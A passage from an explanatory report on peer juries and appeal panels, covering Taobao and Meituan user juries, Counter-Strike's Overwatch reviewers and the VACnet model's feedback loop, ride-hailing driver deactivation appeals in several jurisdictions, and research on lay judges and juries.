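A gap between individual votes does not show how many verdicts it changed, because most disputes were not close enough for one or two biased votes to matter. To estimate the effect on verdicts, Kwan and colleagues simulated 500 days with 1,000 new cases a day. Simulated jurors joined, gained experience, voted and dropped out at the rates found in the real data.

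Kwan and colleagues then decided every simulated case three times: with the real mixture of jurors, with all jurors voting as buyers would, and with all voting as sellers would. Bias changed 0.3 per cent of verdicts if only sellers are biased, and 2.2 per cent if only buyers are. The true figure is probably in between, since both groups seem to be biased and their biases partly cancel out. Kwan and colleagues summarise the effect as no more than 2 per cent of verdicts, or up to about 13,000 of the disputes in the records. When they assumed that more of the cases were close, the upper figure rose to 3.1 per cent.

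This is reassuring only about errors that differ between buyers and sellers, because the method cannot detect errors that the two groups share. If both groups believed whoever had the better photographs, they would vote the same way and the method would find no bias.

The simulation also tested changes to the 7-vote rule. The table shows how each would alter the number of verdicts that bias changes.

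| Change | If only sellers are biased | If only buyers are biased |
|---|---|---|
| Require 16 votes to win | −5% | −17% |
| Give close cases to experienced jurors | −71% | −41% |
| Give close cases to experienced jurors and clear cases to beginners | −63% | −39% |
| Let beginners cast the first five votes, and bring in experienced jurors only for close cases | +10% | +54% |
| Recruit twice as many new jurors | +15% | +17% |

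A 16-vote requirement more than doubled the work for a small improvement. Experienced jurors answered first, so most of the extra votes came from slower jurors with less practice and more bias. Recruiting more newcomers made things worse because they were keen at first and took cases that experienced jurors would otherwise have decided.

The two best policies use what Kwan and colleagues call dynamic allocation, in which the early votes determine who sees the case next. If the first five jurors split three to two, as they did in about 18 per cent of simulated cases, only experienced jurors could cast the remaining votes. The version that also trains beginners gave them the cases in which the first five had agreed, about half of the total. Beginners could practise on these with little harm, because a few biased votes would rarely change the result.

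A benefits agency could adopt the idea, but it could not use the same numbers. A simulated juror needed points worth 5,460 disputes to count as experienced. A claimant who heard six appeals on one day a month would need 76 years to reach that total. The agency could still send split verdicts to a second panel, or to a panel that includes a judge.

### After Taobao

Taobao later closed the jury on its main site, although published accounts disagree on this. Liu writes that it was widely used there by 2020 and is now used frequently on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Lin describes Taobao's system as still running, but did most of the research in 2021.

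Xianyu gives each dispute to a jury of 17 users, and the side that gets nine votes wins. Disputants have complained that some jurors vote in haste without reading the evidence. In one lawsuit over a sale on Xianyu, however, a professional judge accepted the argument from peers' knowledge. The court, in Huazhou, followed the jury's verdict because it reflected the habits and attitudes of people who trade online.

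A third Alibaba jury most resembled Ruth's appeal. Xianghubao was a mutual aid plan whose members shared the cost of one another's serious illnesses, with payments of up to 300,000 yuan. If the plan refused a claim, the patient could ask other members to vote on it. Voters read the evidence, with the patient's name hidden, and a statement from the plan's investigator. The vote counted only if at least 1,000 people took part, and often 100,000 or more did.

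The members who voted on claims also shared the cost of paying them. By early 2020, however, the plan had 104 million members, and the largest payment cost each of them less than a third of a hundredth of a yuan. Members therefore had little financial reason to refuse any one patient, although they would all have lost money if voters had been generous to everyone. Lin gives no figures on how often members reversed a refusal. Xianghubao shut down in January 2022, when the Chinese government tightened its policy on internet companies.

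The best-known successor is the jury that Meituan, a food delivery platform, introduced in 2020. Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge* describes how it works. A restaurant that considers a bad review unfair can appeal, and users vote on whether the review should stay on the restaurant's public page. If more than 11 people vote, the majority decides. If too few vote or there is a tie, Meituan decides. Jurors need a verified account and a purchase in the past three months, and they must complete five practice cases. More than 6 million people have registered, most of them students.

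Viral cases have made the jury popular. In one, a restaurant put sliced carrots into a dish after the customer asked for no carrots. Some users complain that jurors vote for whichever side is funnier or more polite. One juror, Li Yunyi, said she often felt she was guessing what the majority would think instead of using her own judgment. If many jurors do that, their votes are not independent. Li also noticed that couriers, who are often at the centre of a dispute, have no voice in it.

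The jury also helps Meituan legally, apart from any improvement in decisions. Chinese law forbids platforms to remove users' reviews, and the law professor Miao Mingyu counts it as an advantage that the jury lets Meituan deal with unfair reviews without breaking that law. This is also very close to the worry that an organisation could use a panel of peers to shield itself from blame, since Meituan designed the procedure but a customer whose review disappears can blame only other customers.

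### Counter-Strike's Overwatch

In the team shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, some players cheat with software that aims for them or lets them see opponents through walls. Valve's anti-cheat program scans players' computers for such software but misses much of it, so Valve also created Overwatch (unrelated to the game of that name), in which experienced players watched a recording of a suspect's match and decided whether the suspect had cheated. These reviewers were full peers of the suspects because they played the same game under the same rules and could become suspects themselves.

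At first, all the suspects came from reports by other players. Then Valve built VACnet, a deep learning model that also picked suspects. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* summarises a 2018 talk about it by the Valve programmer John McDonald. For each shot, VACnet used the movement of the player's aim from half a second before to a quarter of a second after, along with the weapon, the distance and whether the shot hit. It took 140 shots from eight rounds and estimated how likely a human juror who saw them would be to convict the player. Players played about 600,000 matches a day, too many for any group of volunteers to watch.

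Jurors convicted in 15 to 30 per cent of cases that came from player reports and in 80 to 95 per cent of cases that VACnet submitted. For a while after Valve introduced VACnet in a new two-against-two mode, the conviction rate was 99 per cent.

### Why conviction rates do not measure accuracy

Valve had trained VACnet to predict what jurors would do, so a high conviction rate shows that it predicted them well, but not necessarily that it was right about cheating nine times out of ten. If jurors tended to mistake unusually quick players for cheats, a good model would learn to send them quick players, and the jurors would convict them.

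The figures don't measure the jurors' accuracy either. The table gives two invented juries that would produce the same conviction rates.

| | Careful jury | Hasty jury |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats it convicts | 90% | 95% |
| Honest players it convicts | 2% | 10% |
| **Cases from player reports** | | |
| Suspects who really cheated | 20% | 12% |
| Conviction rate | 20% | 20% |
| Convictions that are wrong | 8% | 44% |
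| **Cases from VACnet** | | |
| Suspects who really cheated | 95% | 89% |
| Conviction rate | 86% | 86% |
| Convictions that are wrong | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Either jury would convict in 20 per cent of the cases reported by players and 86 per cent of those from VACnet. Yet when the hasty jury convicted someone whom a player had reported, it would be wrong almost half the time. To find out which jury it had, Valve would need to mix recordings of people it knew to be honest or cheating into the ordinary cases.

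Conviction rates also leave out cheaters who were never submitted to a jury or whom jurors acquitted. FastML's *How to solve the cheaters problem in Counter Strike*, an article by a critic of Valve, points out that jurors were supposed to convict only if the evidence put guilt beyond reasonable doubt. This protects honest players, but a careful cheater can exploit it by turning the software off for a few rounds and playing badly to make earlier good shots look like luck. FastML complained in early 2020 that cheaters were still everywhere, even though VACnet had been running for about three years with high conviction rates.

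FastML suggested that jurors give a probability instead of a yes or no. Valve already used a trust score to match players, so a suspect whom jurors thought 60 per cent likely to be cheating could get a lower score but keep the account. A benefits panel could use the same idea more kindly. If its members are only 60 per cent sure that a claim is too high, the agency could telephone the claimant and keep paying in the meantime.

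### When the jurors' verdicts train the model

VACnet learned from the same jurors who judged its cases. This created a loop:

1. Jurors watched recordings and decided who had cheated.
2. Valve trained VACnet on their verdicts.
3. VACnet searched new matches for players whom it expected jurors to convict, and sent those cases to them.
4. The new verdicts became training data for the next version of VACnet.

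The loop helped Valve keep up with cheaters who changed their methods. When jurors learned to recognise a new kind of cheating, VACnet could learn it from them. Valve also kept using players' reports as a source of cases. This mattered because a model trained only on cases it had flagged itself would rarely get examples of cheating it had missed.

VACnet sent cases to jurors and was trained on their verdicts, so it could not correct a mistake that the jurors kept making. Convictions of quick but honest players trained it to flag more quick play, and acquittals of careful cheats trained it to treat careful cheating as honest play. Players' reports did not solve this, because the same pool of jurors judged those cases too. Jurors may also have become readier to convict as VACnet sent them more guilty players. From early December 2017, its cases produced more convictions than acquittals, and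 a juror who has convicted the last five suspects may watch the sixth less carefully.

Ruth's agency would create the same loop if it trained its software on caseworkers' decisions. If the agency recorded Ruth's flag as correct because her caseworker had confirmed it, the next version of the software would be trained on one more example in which the outdated register appeared to be right. Breaking the loop requires some training data from outside it, for example from investigators who visit a random sample of claimants, including people the software never flagged.

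The loop also depended on the jurors being people. Someone later wrote a program that posed as a juror and submitted verdicts. Such a program is hard to detect from its verdicts. If it convicted every suspect referred by VACnet without looking at the recording, it would agree with the human jurors 80 to 95 per cent of the time, perhaps more often than a conscientious player who sometimes had doubts. VACnet would then be trained on verdicts that confirmed all its referrals, including the mistaken ones.

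Valve later restricted Overwatch to reviewers it trusted. This makes impostors less likely, and a small group can gain the kind of experience that reduced bias on Taobao. It also lets Valve choose who judges its players and gives the blind spots of a few people more influence on the model.

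## Appeals by drivers removed from ride-hailing apps

In New York City, a driver whom Uber has removed from its app can appeal to a panel of five drivers. Staff make some of these removals and others are automated. Unlike the juries on Taobao and in Counter-Strike, the panel meets the driver, who may lose a living if the appeal fails. It is therefore the closest working example of the peer panel that might hear Ruth's appeal. Most of the figures come from organisations that disagree about whether the panel works well.

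### How a driver loses an account

Uber and Lyft call removal "deactivation". It can follow an expired document, a failed background check, low ratings, suspected fraud or a passenger's complaint. Software seems to make more of the decision for some of these reasons than for others.

Gregory Hardin lost his Uber account two weeks after he bought a new phone. He told Walk-Morris (2026), in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*, that Uber had flagged him, presumably with fraud-detection software, for logging in from another device. The *2021 Annual Narrative Report* of Drivers Union, a Seattle group that represents drivers, describes a couple who bought a $50,000 car so that both could drive it for an app. The mechanic who inspected the car wrote 2021 on the form instead of 2022, and the company removed the account for "fraudulent documents". The couple explained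 the mistake and sent in a corrected form, so a reviewer only had to compare the two forms, but the company rejected their appeal and called its decision final.

Staff do more when a passenger complains. Fair Work Commission's *Anwar Kareem Al Hussein v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), a decision by Australia's national employment tribunal, sets out one such removal:

1. On 24 May 2025 the police asked Uber for information about a passenger's complaint against Anwar Al Hussein, who had driven for Uber since 2016.
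2. The next day Uber put his account on hold.
3. On 27 May an Uber employee telephoned the person who had booked the trip. This person had not been in the car, but said that the passenger, a friend, had reported that the driver kissed her without her consent.
4. Minutes later, an employee telephoned Al Hussein, who denied it.
5. On 2 June Uber sent him a preliminary notice, which also cited a complaint from several years earlier. The notice offered him a discussion. He asked for one three times, but nobody called.
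6. On 10 June Uber removed him.

*UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) quotes Uber describing its process as "controlled by humans". That fits Al Hussein's case, but it can't be true of every removal. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. It also cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the company later cleared them.

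Removed drivers often don't know what they have to disprove. Uber now notifies drivers in the app when there is a complaint and lets them give their side on an online form. But Wishnia, in *NYC App-Based Drivers*, reports that the description of the complaint is short because Uber doesn't want the driver to identify the passenger. When Uber suspects fraud, it withholds the details so that drivers can't learn to evade its checks, according to a court complaint quoted in Lebowitz's *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (2026). Both reasons are sensible, but they leave an honest driver with few specifics to respond to.

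### New York's panel of five drivers

Uber agreed to an appeals process in 2016, when it recognised the Independent Drivers Guild as a representative of its New York drivers. The Guild belongs to a regional branch of the Machinists union, but Quartz's *Uber drivers fired in New York can now appeal before a panel* noted at the time that it was not itself a union and that drivers had not voted for it.

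A removed driver applies to Uber for an appeal through an online form. If Uber accepts the application, the driver appears before five other drivers, whom the Guild and Uber select. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that runs private hearings, oversees the session. Drivers can argue their own case or have someone from the Guild argue it for them.

According to *Driver deactivation review panel* (Everett, 2020), Uber's rules bar the review panel from hearing appeals about criminal activity on the app, such as theft or reckless driving, and about physical or sexual altercations. Drivers with low ratings or out-of-date documents go through separate channels. Uber decides case by case whether the panel may hear anything else. *Uber-Backed Group Opposes Bill to Protect Drivers From Unfair Deactivations* (Khafagy, 2025) describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering any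 safety-related allegation.

These exclusions keep out some of the cases in which a peer's knowledge would be most useful. One New York driver said a passenger vomited in the back seat and, after he stopped the car and asked her to be sick outside, accused him of sexual harassment. Anyone who drives at weekends has probably had a drunk passenger, and may know better than an office worker how such a dispute starts and what a driver would normally do. But under the 2020 rules, Uber could refuse to let the panel hear an appeal like his.

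Uber has reason to be careful, though, because a panel of five drivers could wrongly reinstate a driver who goes on to assault another passenger, and passengers have no seat on the panel. On 1 June 2026, Uber faced 3,571 lawsuits accusing its drivers of sexual misconduct, according to Reuters' *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). Wrongly overturning a decision can therefore do far more harm here than in Ruth's case, where it would cost the agency some money. A panel that included passengers, or a judge, could hear safety complaints with less risk of in-group bias.

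The panel's independence is also in doubt. Uber has given the Guild significant funding since the Guild began, but neither will disclose how much. The Guild helped to design the panel, chooses its members together with Uber, and represents drivers who appear before it. Uber's control of eligibility probably matters more than any influence on the members, because even a generous panel can help only the drivers whose cases Uber allows it to hear.

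### Two opposite success rates

In October 2025 the Guild's president, Brendan Sexton, said that its "driver-led process" had reinstated more than 4,000 New York drivers in the previous year, 90 per cent of the cases it had opened. The Guild also claimed to have won every case that went to arbitration. Sexton was responding to a survey of 341 removed drivers by the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a rival organisation. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights group, analysed the answers. Khafagy (2025) reported in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* that 95 per cent of the 154 drivers who had appealed to Uber were still locked out, as were 98 per cent of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft.

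The Guild's 90 per cent success rate and the survey's 95 per cent failure rate could both be accurate if drivers who won their appeals were much less likely to answer the survey. If 4,000 reinstatements were 90 per cent of the Guild's cases, it opened about 4,440 and lost about 440. The survey found about 146 Uber drivers whose appeals had failed and 8 who were back at work. It would have found the same numbers if a third of the Guild's 440 unsuccessful drivers had answered, but only 8 of the 4,000 successful ones.

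Such a lopsided response is plausible, because the survey was aimed at drivers with a grievance and the Alliance was campaigning for a law against unfair removals. Someone who lost a week's work over a missing form and then went back to driving had little reason to take part. Not all the respondents had used the Guild. Some had telephoned or emailed the company, used the app, or gone to the Alliance for help, and the 95 per cent covers all these routes.

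The types of case probably differed too. The Guild told Wishnia that companies often remove drivers "permanently" for a late vehicle inspection or missing licence papers, then reinstate them once the problem is fixed. False accusations by passengers are harder to disprove, though dashboard camera footage can help. In the survey, 37 per cent of the drivers removed by Uber said a customer complaint was the reason.

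The Guild's total seems too large to consist mainly of recent permanent removals from Uber. Uber said that it had permanently removed fewer than 2 per cent of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025. Wishnia estimates that this would be about 1,500 people, or 3,000 in a full year, compared with the 4,000 the Guild says it got reinstated. Uber could not confirm the Guild's figure and suggested that it might include drivers removed more than a year earlier. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to Uber's court complaint, the company has removed just over 12,000 New York drivers since July 2019, or fewer than 2,000 a year, although this may leave out people who have since returned.

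Uber's 2020 rules sent drivers with out-of-date documents somewhere other than the five-driver panel. If many of the 4,000 drivers had only let an inspection lapse, the panel never voted on their cases. The Guild's figure would then mostly measure how well its staff help drivers with paperwork. That help is useful to the drivers, but the figure wouldn't measure how well peers judge appeals.

Even a separate reinstatement rate for the panel would be hard to interpret, as conviction rates in Counter-Strike are. A rate of 90 per cent could come from a careful panel that hears mostly wrongful removals, or from one that reinstates almost anyone.

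Peers are also only one part of the procedure. A driver who wins has had a case that Uber agreed to hear, a second look at the evidence and perhaps a representative, any of which could have affected the result. To find out what the five drivers add, Uber and the Guild would need a randomised trial like the one suggested earlier for benefit appeals. The trial would compare the five drivers with a single arbitrator and give the drivers appealing in both groups the same help.

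### Drivers as representatives in Seattle

In Seattle, drivers helped others appeal their removal but did not decide cases. The city's Deactivation Rights Ordinance, which took effect in July 2021, was the first law in the United States to let ride-hailing drivers challenge a removal through arbitration. The city paid for a resolution centre to help them, and Drivers Union, a group affiliated with the Teamsters union, ran it. Most of the group's staff and board were current or former drivers. They worked alongside lawyers and could help drivers in 14 languages.

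In its first six months the centre represented 479 drivers. About 27 per cent had lost their accounts over a background check, another 27 per cent over a customer's complaint, and 18 per cent over a document. Driving experience helps in all these cases, for example in recognising that someone else caused an accident on a driver's record. The staff also noticed that many drivers could not renew the papers they needed because the county had in effect stopped processing permits for four months. Drivers Union helped get the authorities to suspend permit enforcement at the airport during the backlog. A panel that heard one appeal at a time might have reinstated a few of these drivers without finding the cause.

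Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023) evaluated the scheme for the University of Washington in *Deactivation with and without Representation*. They analysed 1,420 cases from July 2021 to January 2023, surveyed 134 drivers and held focus groups with 16. About 80 per cent of the drivers the centre helped got their accounts back. More than half the removals were for minor problems such as an expired licence, a scanned copy where the company wanted an original, or a false result in an automated background check. Someone who knew the system could often fix these without persuading anyone to change a judgment.

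The 80 per cent figure also depends on when the researchers counted. In the first six months, the centre recovered only 140 accounts, equal to 29 per cent of the drivers it represented. Many of the others were presumably still waiting. The median driver who eventually returned had spent 111 days off the app, so help often came after months without pay. Anwar Abdella, one of the last to return, said that two drunk passengers had attacked him after he stopped to let one of them be sick. The police soon dropped the case, but Uber took almost a year to reactivate his account.

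Companies had removed white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but more of the drivers of colour got their accounts back. Schwartz and colleagues inferred that companies were removing drivers of colour more often for problems that were easy to resolve. That is plausible, but the result could also depend on which drivers went to the centre. The researchers noted that the companies' own support channels are hard to use for immigrants who don't speak English as a first language. If white drivers more often resolved simple problems by telephone, only their harder cases would have reached the centre, and fewer of them would have got their accounts back. Lyft made a related objection, that the study ignored the other ways drivers could ask for a review.

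A statewide system replaced Seattle's scheme in 2023, with the support of Uber, Lyft and Drivers Union, and kept drivers as representatives. The Washington State Legislature requires the organisation that represents drivers to give them a right to join, so they have some control over who speaks for them. But like New York's panel, the state's appeals process excludes the most serious accusations. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* lists assault, harassment and deliberate fraud among them.

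### What the percentages count

In Chicago, companies reinstated fewer than 4 per cent of more than 30,000 removed drivers, according to city data that Walk-Morris cites. The gap between this rate and New York's 90 per cent and Seattle's 80 does not by itself show that involving other drivers helps, because the Chicago figure counts all removed drivers, including those who never appealed. If 5 per cent of them had appealed and 80 per cent of those had won, the rate would also be 4 per cent.

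| Place | Drivers' role in appeals | Share reinstated | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (the Guild's figure) | Peers judge eligible appeals, and the Guild represents drivers | 90% | Cases that the Guild opened in a year |
| New York (the survey) | Varied with the route the driver took | 5% | 154 surveyed drivers who had appealed to Uber |
| Seattle | Current and former drivers help to represent them | About 80% | Drivers whom the centre assisted |
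| Chicago | No formal role | Under 4% | All removed drivers |

Comparing these schemes would require knowing, for each one, how many drivers the companies removed, how many appealed, how many returned, and how many of those who returned had done nothing to justify removal. Chicago's figure suggests that an appeals process can reach very few of the people it might help. Illinois passed a law in August 2026 that allows drivers to unionise and prepares for a new appeals process, but it is too recent to have results.

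### A professional tribunal in Australia

Australian law gave Al Hussein a remedy that a New York driver lacked. It lets some drivers challenge an "unfair deactivation" before the Fair Work Commission, even if the company accuses them of serious misconduct. A single professional, Commissioner Sloan, heard oral evidence from Al Hussein and a senior manager at Uber. In October 2025, Sloan found that Uber had not established serious misconduct and had not followed the official code on removals. He ordered Uber to reactivate the account and restore the lost pay, with the two sides to discuss the amount.

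New York's rules would probably have kept this case from the panel, because it involved an allegation of sexual misconduct. The important difference is that Uber could not declare the case ineligible and had to bring evidence to an independent body that could make it pay. It matters less that a professional decided the case, since a panel of drivers with the same powers could also have noticed that Uber never held the discussion it had offered. One decision doesn't show how often the commission gets such cases right. The ruling came 136 days after the removal, longer than the median wait in Seattle.

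### New York's blocked law

The New York City Council's Local Law 52 requires Uber and Lyft to have just cause, or a genuine economic reason, before they remove a driver. They must usually give 14 days' notice, except in cases of "egregious misconduct". The law covers removals since 2019, and drivers can appeal through the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection or in court. The Taxi Workers Alliance helped draft the law. The Guild opposed it, arguing that a city bureaucracy would replace a process that already worked for drivers.

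Work-Bites' *NYC Taxi Union Calls for Law to Stop Unfair Firings* described a proposal to send appeals to a panel that the department would create. Such a panel would be independent of Uber, but its members might not be drivers. A city could provide both independence and review by peers by reserving some seats for drivers and letting the department, instead of the companies, decide which appeals qualify.

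The Council passed the law in January 2026 over a veto by former mayor Eric Adams. Uber and Lyft sued in June, objecting to the notice period, to giving drivers details of passengers' complaints, and to having to prove that a removal was justified. In July, days before the law was due to take effect, Judge Gregory Woods issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks the law while the lawsuits continue. According to *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice* (Wiessner, 2026), the judge thought the companies were likely to show that the law severely impaired their contracts for the benefit of "a narrow class of drivers".

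The judge noted that Uber removed only about 1 per cent of its drivers. Reason's *NYC law could force Uber and Lyft to keep dangerous drivers* (2026), an opinion article against the law, adds that some of them surely deserved it, so the number of wrongly removed drivers would be tiny. It also objects to the planned compliance office, which would have cost $73.4 million. The objection to the cost is fair, but counting only the drivers who lose their accounts understates how many people benefit. If companies removed 1 per cent of drivers every year, about 5 per cent would lose their accounts within five years, and none of them would know in advance. In the Alliance's survey, 88 per cent of respondents had bought a car to do the job. Delivery workers also say that the threat of removal makes them hurry, so it affects even people who never lose an account.

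Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that unions and workers' rights groups have asked the federal appeals court to lift the injunction. The law was still blocked in early November 2026, when Lebowitz reported that Uber, Instacart and Amazon had sued on 28 October to stop a similar law for delivery workers. From January, that law would require companies to give reasons, use gradual discipline and allow an independent appeal. Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* announced that a federal appeals court had refused to block a Seattle law that makes delivery companies set clear policies on removal. The Seattle ruling may not help New York, whose law for drivers goes further by restricting the reasons for which a company can remove someone.

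### The European right to human review

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR by requiring that a human make any decision to suspend or remove a worker. The platform must give written reasons. The worker or their representative can then ask the platform for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

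Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Most drivers in the EU therefore still depend on older laws, though the Dutch fine suggests these can be powerful when a regulator enforces them.

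Under the directive, the human reviewer works for the platform, which also chooses the reviewer. Had the directive applied to Al Hussein, Uber could have pointed out that its employees telephoned him, read his messages and made the decision themselves. The right to a written reply within two weeks would have been an improvement for him, but the reply would have come from the company that had just removed him. The directive lets workers' representatives request a review, so an experienced driver could help a colleague prepare the request, much as Seattle's drivers did, but would have no vote on the outcome.

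## Lay members in courts and tribunals

Courts have let lay people vote on other people's cases for centuries, and researchers have studied the results far more closely than those of driver panels or online juries. People rather than software made nearly all the decisions discussed in this section. An exception is the Post Office scandal, in which courts in the United Kingdom convicted hundreds of people after an accounting program showed losses that were often false.

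### Where lay people judge

*Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost two-thirds of the world's countries let lay people help decide criminal cases. Many countries also use them in civil disputes. Juries are most common in countries whose law descends from England's.

Mixed courts, in which lay and professional judges decide together, are more common in continental Europe and countries with similar legal systems. In Japan, for example, six lay people and three professionals try serious crimes. An Austrian labour court has one professional judge, one lay judge from the employers' side and one from the employees' side. A tribunal for ride-hailing drivers could similarly have a professional judge, a driver and a member from the company, and the professional would have the deciding vote whenever the other two disagreed.

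Lay magistrates in England and Wales try less serious crimes in groups of two or three, without a jury. A legal adviser helps them with points of law. Together with professional district judges, they handle about 98 per cent of criminal cases, so a defendant is far more likely to be tried by magistrates than by a jury. Magistrates tend to punish less severely than district judges, mainly because they pay more attention to the individual offender. They are volunteers, and have long been whiter, older and more middle-class than the people they judge.

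A few countries also have lay courts outside the ordinary legal system. After the genocide of 1994, Rwanda appointed about 250,000 people as judges in its village courts, called gacaca, which had tried some 1.9 million cases by 2012. These judges were peers of the accused in a strong sense. They came from the same communities and knew a great deal about what had happened. They had a week's training, and many had not finished primary school. The authorities eventually removed about 35 per cent of them for ineffectiveness, corruption or involvement in the genocide.

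### How often judges and juries agree

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago asked the judges in 3,576 American criminal trials what verdict they would have reached without a jury.

| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted | Jury could not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 13.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Judge would have convicted | 16.9% | 62.0% | 4.4% |

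Judge and jury agreed in about three-quarters of the trials. Hans and colleagues report that later studies found similar levels of agreement in criminal and civil cases. Judges and juries who both convict most defendants will often agree by chance, so the agreement rate is weaker evidence of jury competence than it appears, though people often cite it for this purpose. Among the trials that ended in a verdict, judge and jury agreed 80 per cent of the time. If each had convicted at the same rate but chosen the defendants at random, they would have agreed 62 per cent of the time.

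The rate at which judges and juries agree also does not show how often either is right. When a judge and a jury disagree about whether someone committed a crime, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree in 20 per cent of cases, their average accuracy cannot be higher than 90 per cent, and it is lower if they sometimes make the same mistake.

Cases in which the jury acquitted a defendant the judge would have convicted were about eight times as common as the reverse. Juries tended to differ from the judge when the evidence was close, and Kalven and Zeisel thought that doubt about the facts freed jurors to follow their own sense of justice. Jurors may also have wanted stronger proof than judges did, and judges sometimes knew about earlier convictions that the jury had not heard of.

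Jurors who acquit someone who is probably guilty may be doing their job, because the law allows them to convict only if they have no reasonable doubt. A panel of claimants would have no such instruction unless the legislature wrote one. If the agency told its panel to restore every payment unless the evidence against the claimant was overwhelming, the panel would wrongly overturn more decisions, but it would be following instructions.

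### Expert and technical evidence

Critics of juries doubt that lay people can follow expert testimony. Shari Diamond and colleagues were allowed to film the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may submit written questions for witnesses. The jurors submitted 829 questions, and the judges allowed about three-quarters of them. Many jurors asked how an expert had reached a conclusion, so they were evidently not accepting it on the expert's credentials alone.

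In 2011 Valerie Hans, David Kaye and others published an experiment in which 480 people from a Delaware jury pool watched a mock trial. An expert testified about mitochondrial DNA, which can link a hair to a suspect but is the same in everyone who shares a maternal line. Most participants understood the evidence moderately well, though some misinterpreted it or drew wrong conclusions from it. People with more education, particularly those who had taken more mathematics and science courses, understood it better.

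Deliberation can help a jury use what its members know. Hans and colleagues distinguish verdict-driven deliberation, in which jurors vote first and then defend their positions, from evidence-driven deliberation, in which they go through the facts before anyone votes. The evidence-driven approach tends to bring out more of what jurors remember and leads to fewer deadlocks. Ruth's panel could easily adopt this approach by agreeing on what it knows about the deposits before discussing the €310.

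Jurors can only assess the evidence the parties give them. In a lawsuit between two companies, each side can pay an expert to find flaws in the other's case. Ruth could not pay anyone to examine the agency's software, so her panel might hear only from the analyst who maintains it.

### How the choice of members affects decisions

In 2006 the psychologist Samuel Sommers published an experiment with 29 six-person mock juries. A Michigan court had summoned many of the participants for real jury service. The juries watched a summary of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. Some juries were all white, and others had four white and two Black members.

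| | All-white juries | Mixed juries |
|---|---|---|
| Length of deliberation | 38 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Facts of the case that members mentioned | 26 | 30 |
| Factual mistakes | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| White jurors who favoured conviction before discussion | 51% | 34% |

White jurors mentioned more facts and made fewer mistakes when they sat on a racially mixed jury, so the benefit did not come only from Black jurors supplying facts that the others had missed. Fewer white jurors on mixed juries favoured conviction even before anyone had spoken. They may have prepared more carefully because they expected to explain themselves to people unlike them. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 29 juries.

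Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson found a similar pattern in more than 700 real felony trials in two Florida counties. Chance largely determined who was in each day's jury pool. When the pool had no Black members, juries convicted 81 per cent of Black defendants and 66 per cent of white ones. When it had at least one, the rates were 71 and 73 per cent. The strength of the evidence should not depend on who answered a jury summons that day, so some of the verdicts must have been wrong, though the study can't identify which.

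Lawyers can undo the effect of drawing jurors at random. In many American courts, each side may remove some potential jurors without giving a reason. Hans and colleagues cite research on death-penalty trials in which lawyers removed Black potential jurors 2.5 times as often as white ones, although the Supreme Court has forbidden removal on grounds of race. England and Canada have abolished removal without a stated reason. If an agency could reject members of a claimants' panel without explanation, it could remove anyone known for asking awkward questions.

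Most American jurisdictions also exclude people with felony convictions from juries, although in one respect they are the closest peers a defendant has. The usual justification is that they would side with the accused. James Binnall's research, which Hans and colleagues review, found that they did not disproportionately favour defendants. That finding is more encouraging than the large gap between beginners on Taobao's jury. But it may not apply to claimants who decide whether to waive debts, because a juror with a criminal record gains nothing when a stranger goes free.

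Serving also seems to improve people's opinion of courts. In surveys in the United States and in the Argentine province of Neuquén, former jurors usually thought well of the jury, and one American study found that people became more likely to vote in elections after serving on criminal juries. People who only hear about a verdict can react very differently, as in Uruguay, which abolished its jury after the public objected to the acquittal of a prominent businessman.

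### Professional judges in mixed courts

A mixed court appears to combine the legal knowledge of professional judges with the experience of ordinary people who sit as lay judges. Their votes usually count equally, but Hans and colleagues report that the professionals dominate the discussion and that lay judges rarely disagree with them. The professional judge runs the hearing and has usually read the file, which the lay judges generally have not. A 1972 study of German courts found that lay judges rarely changed a verdict on guilt but had some influence on sentences.

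Giving lay members a majority may not be enough to give them influence. In Córdoba province, Argentina, eight lay people sit with three professionals, one of whom votes only to break a tie. More than three-quarters of the verdicts are unanimous, possibly because the cases are clear, the judges argue well, or lay members feel unable to object. When members disagree, the lay ones tend to be more lenient. In Japan the majority must include at least one professional, and the conviction rate has stayed at 98 per cent or above since lay people joined the court in 2009. Japanese prosecutors are known for bringing only strong cases, so the conviction rate alone does not show that lay members have no influence.

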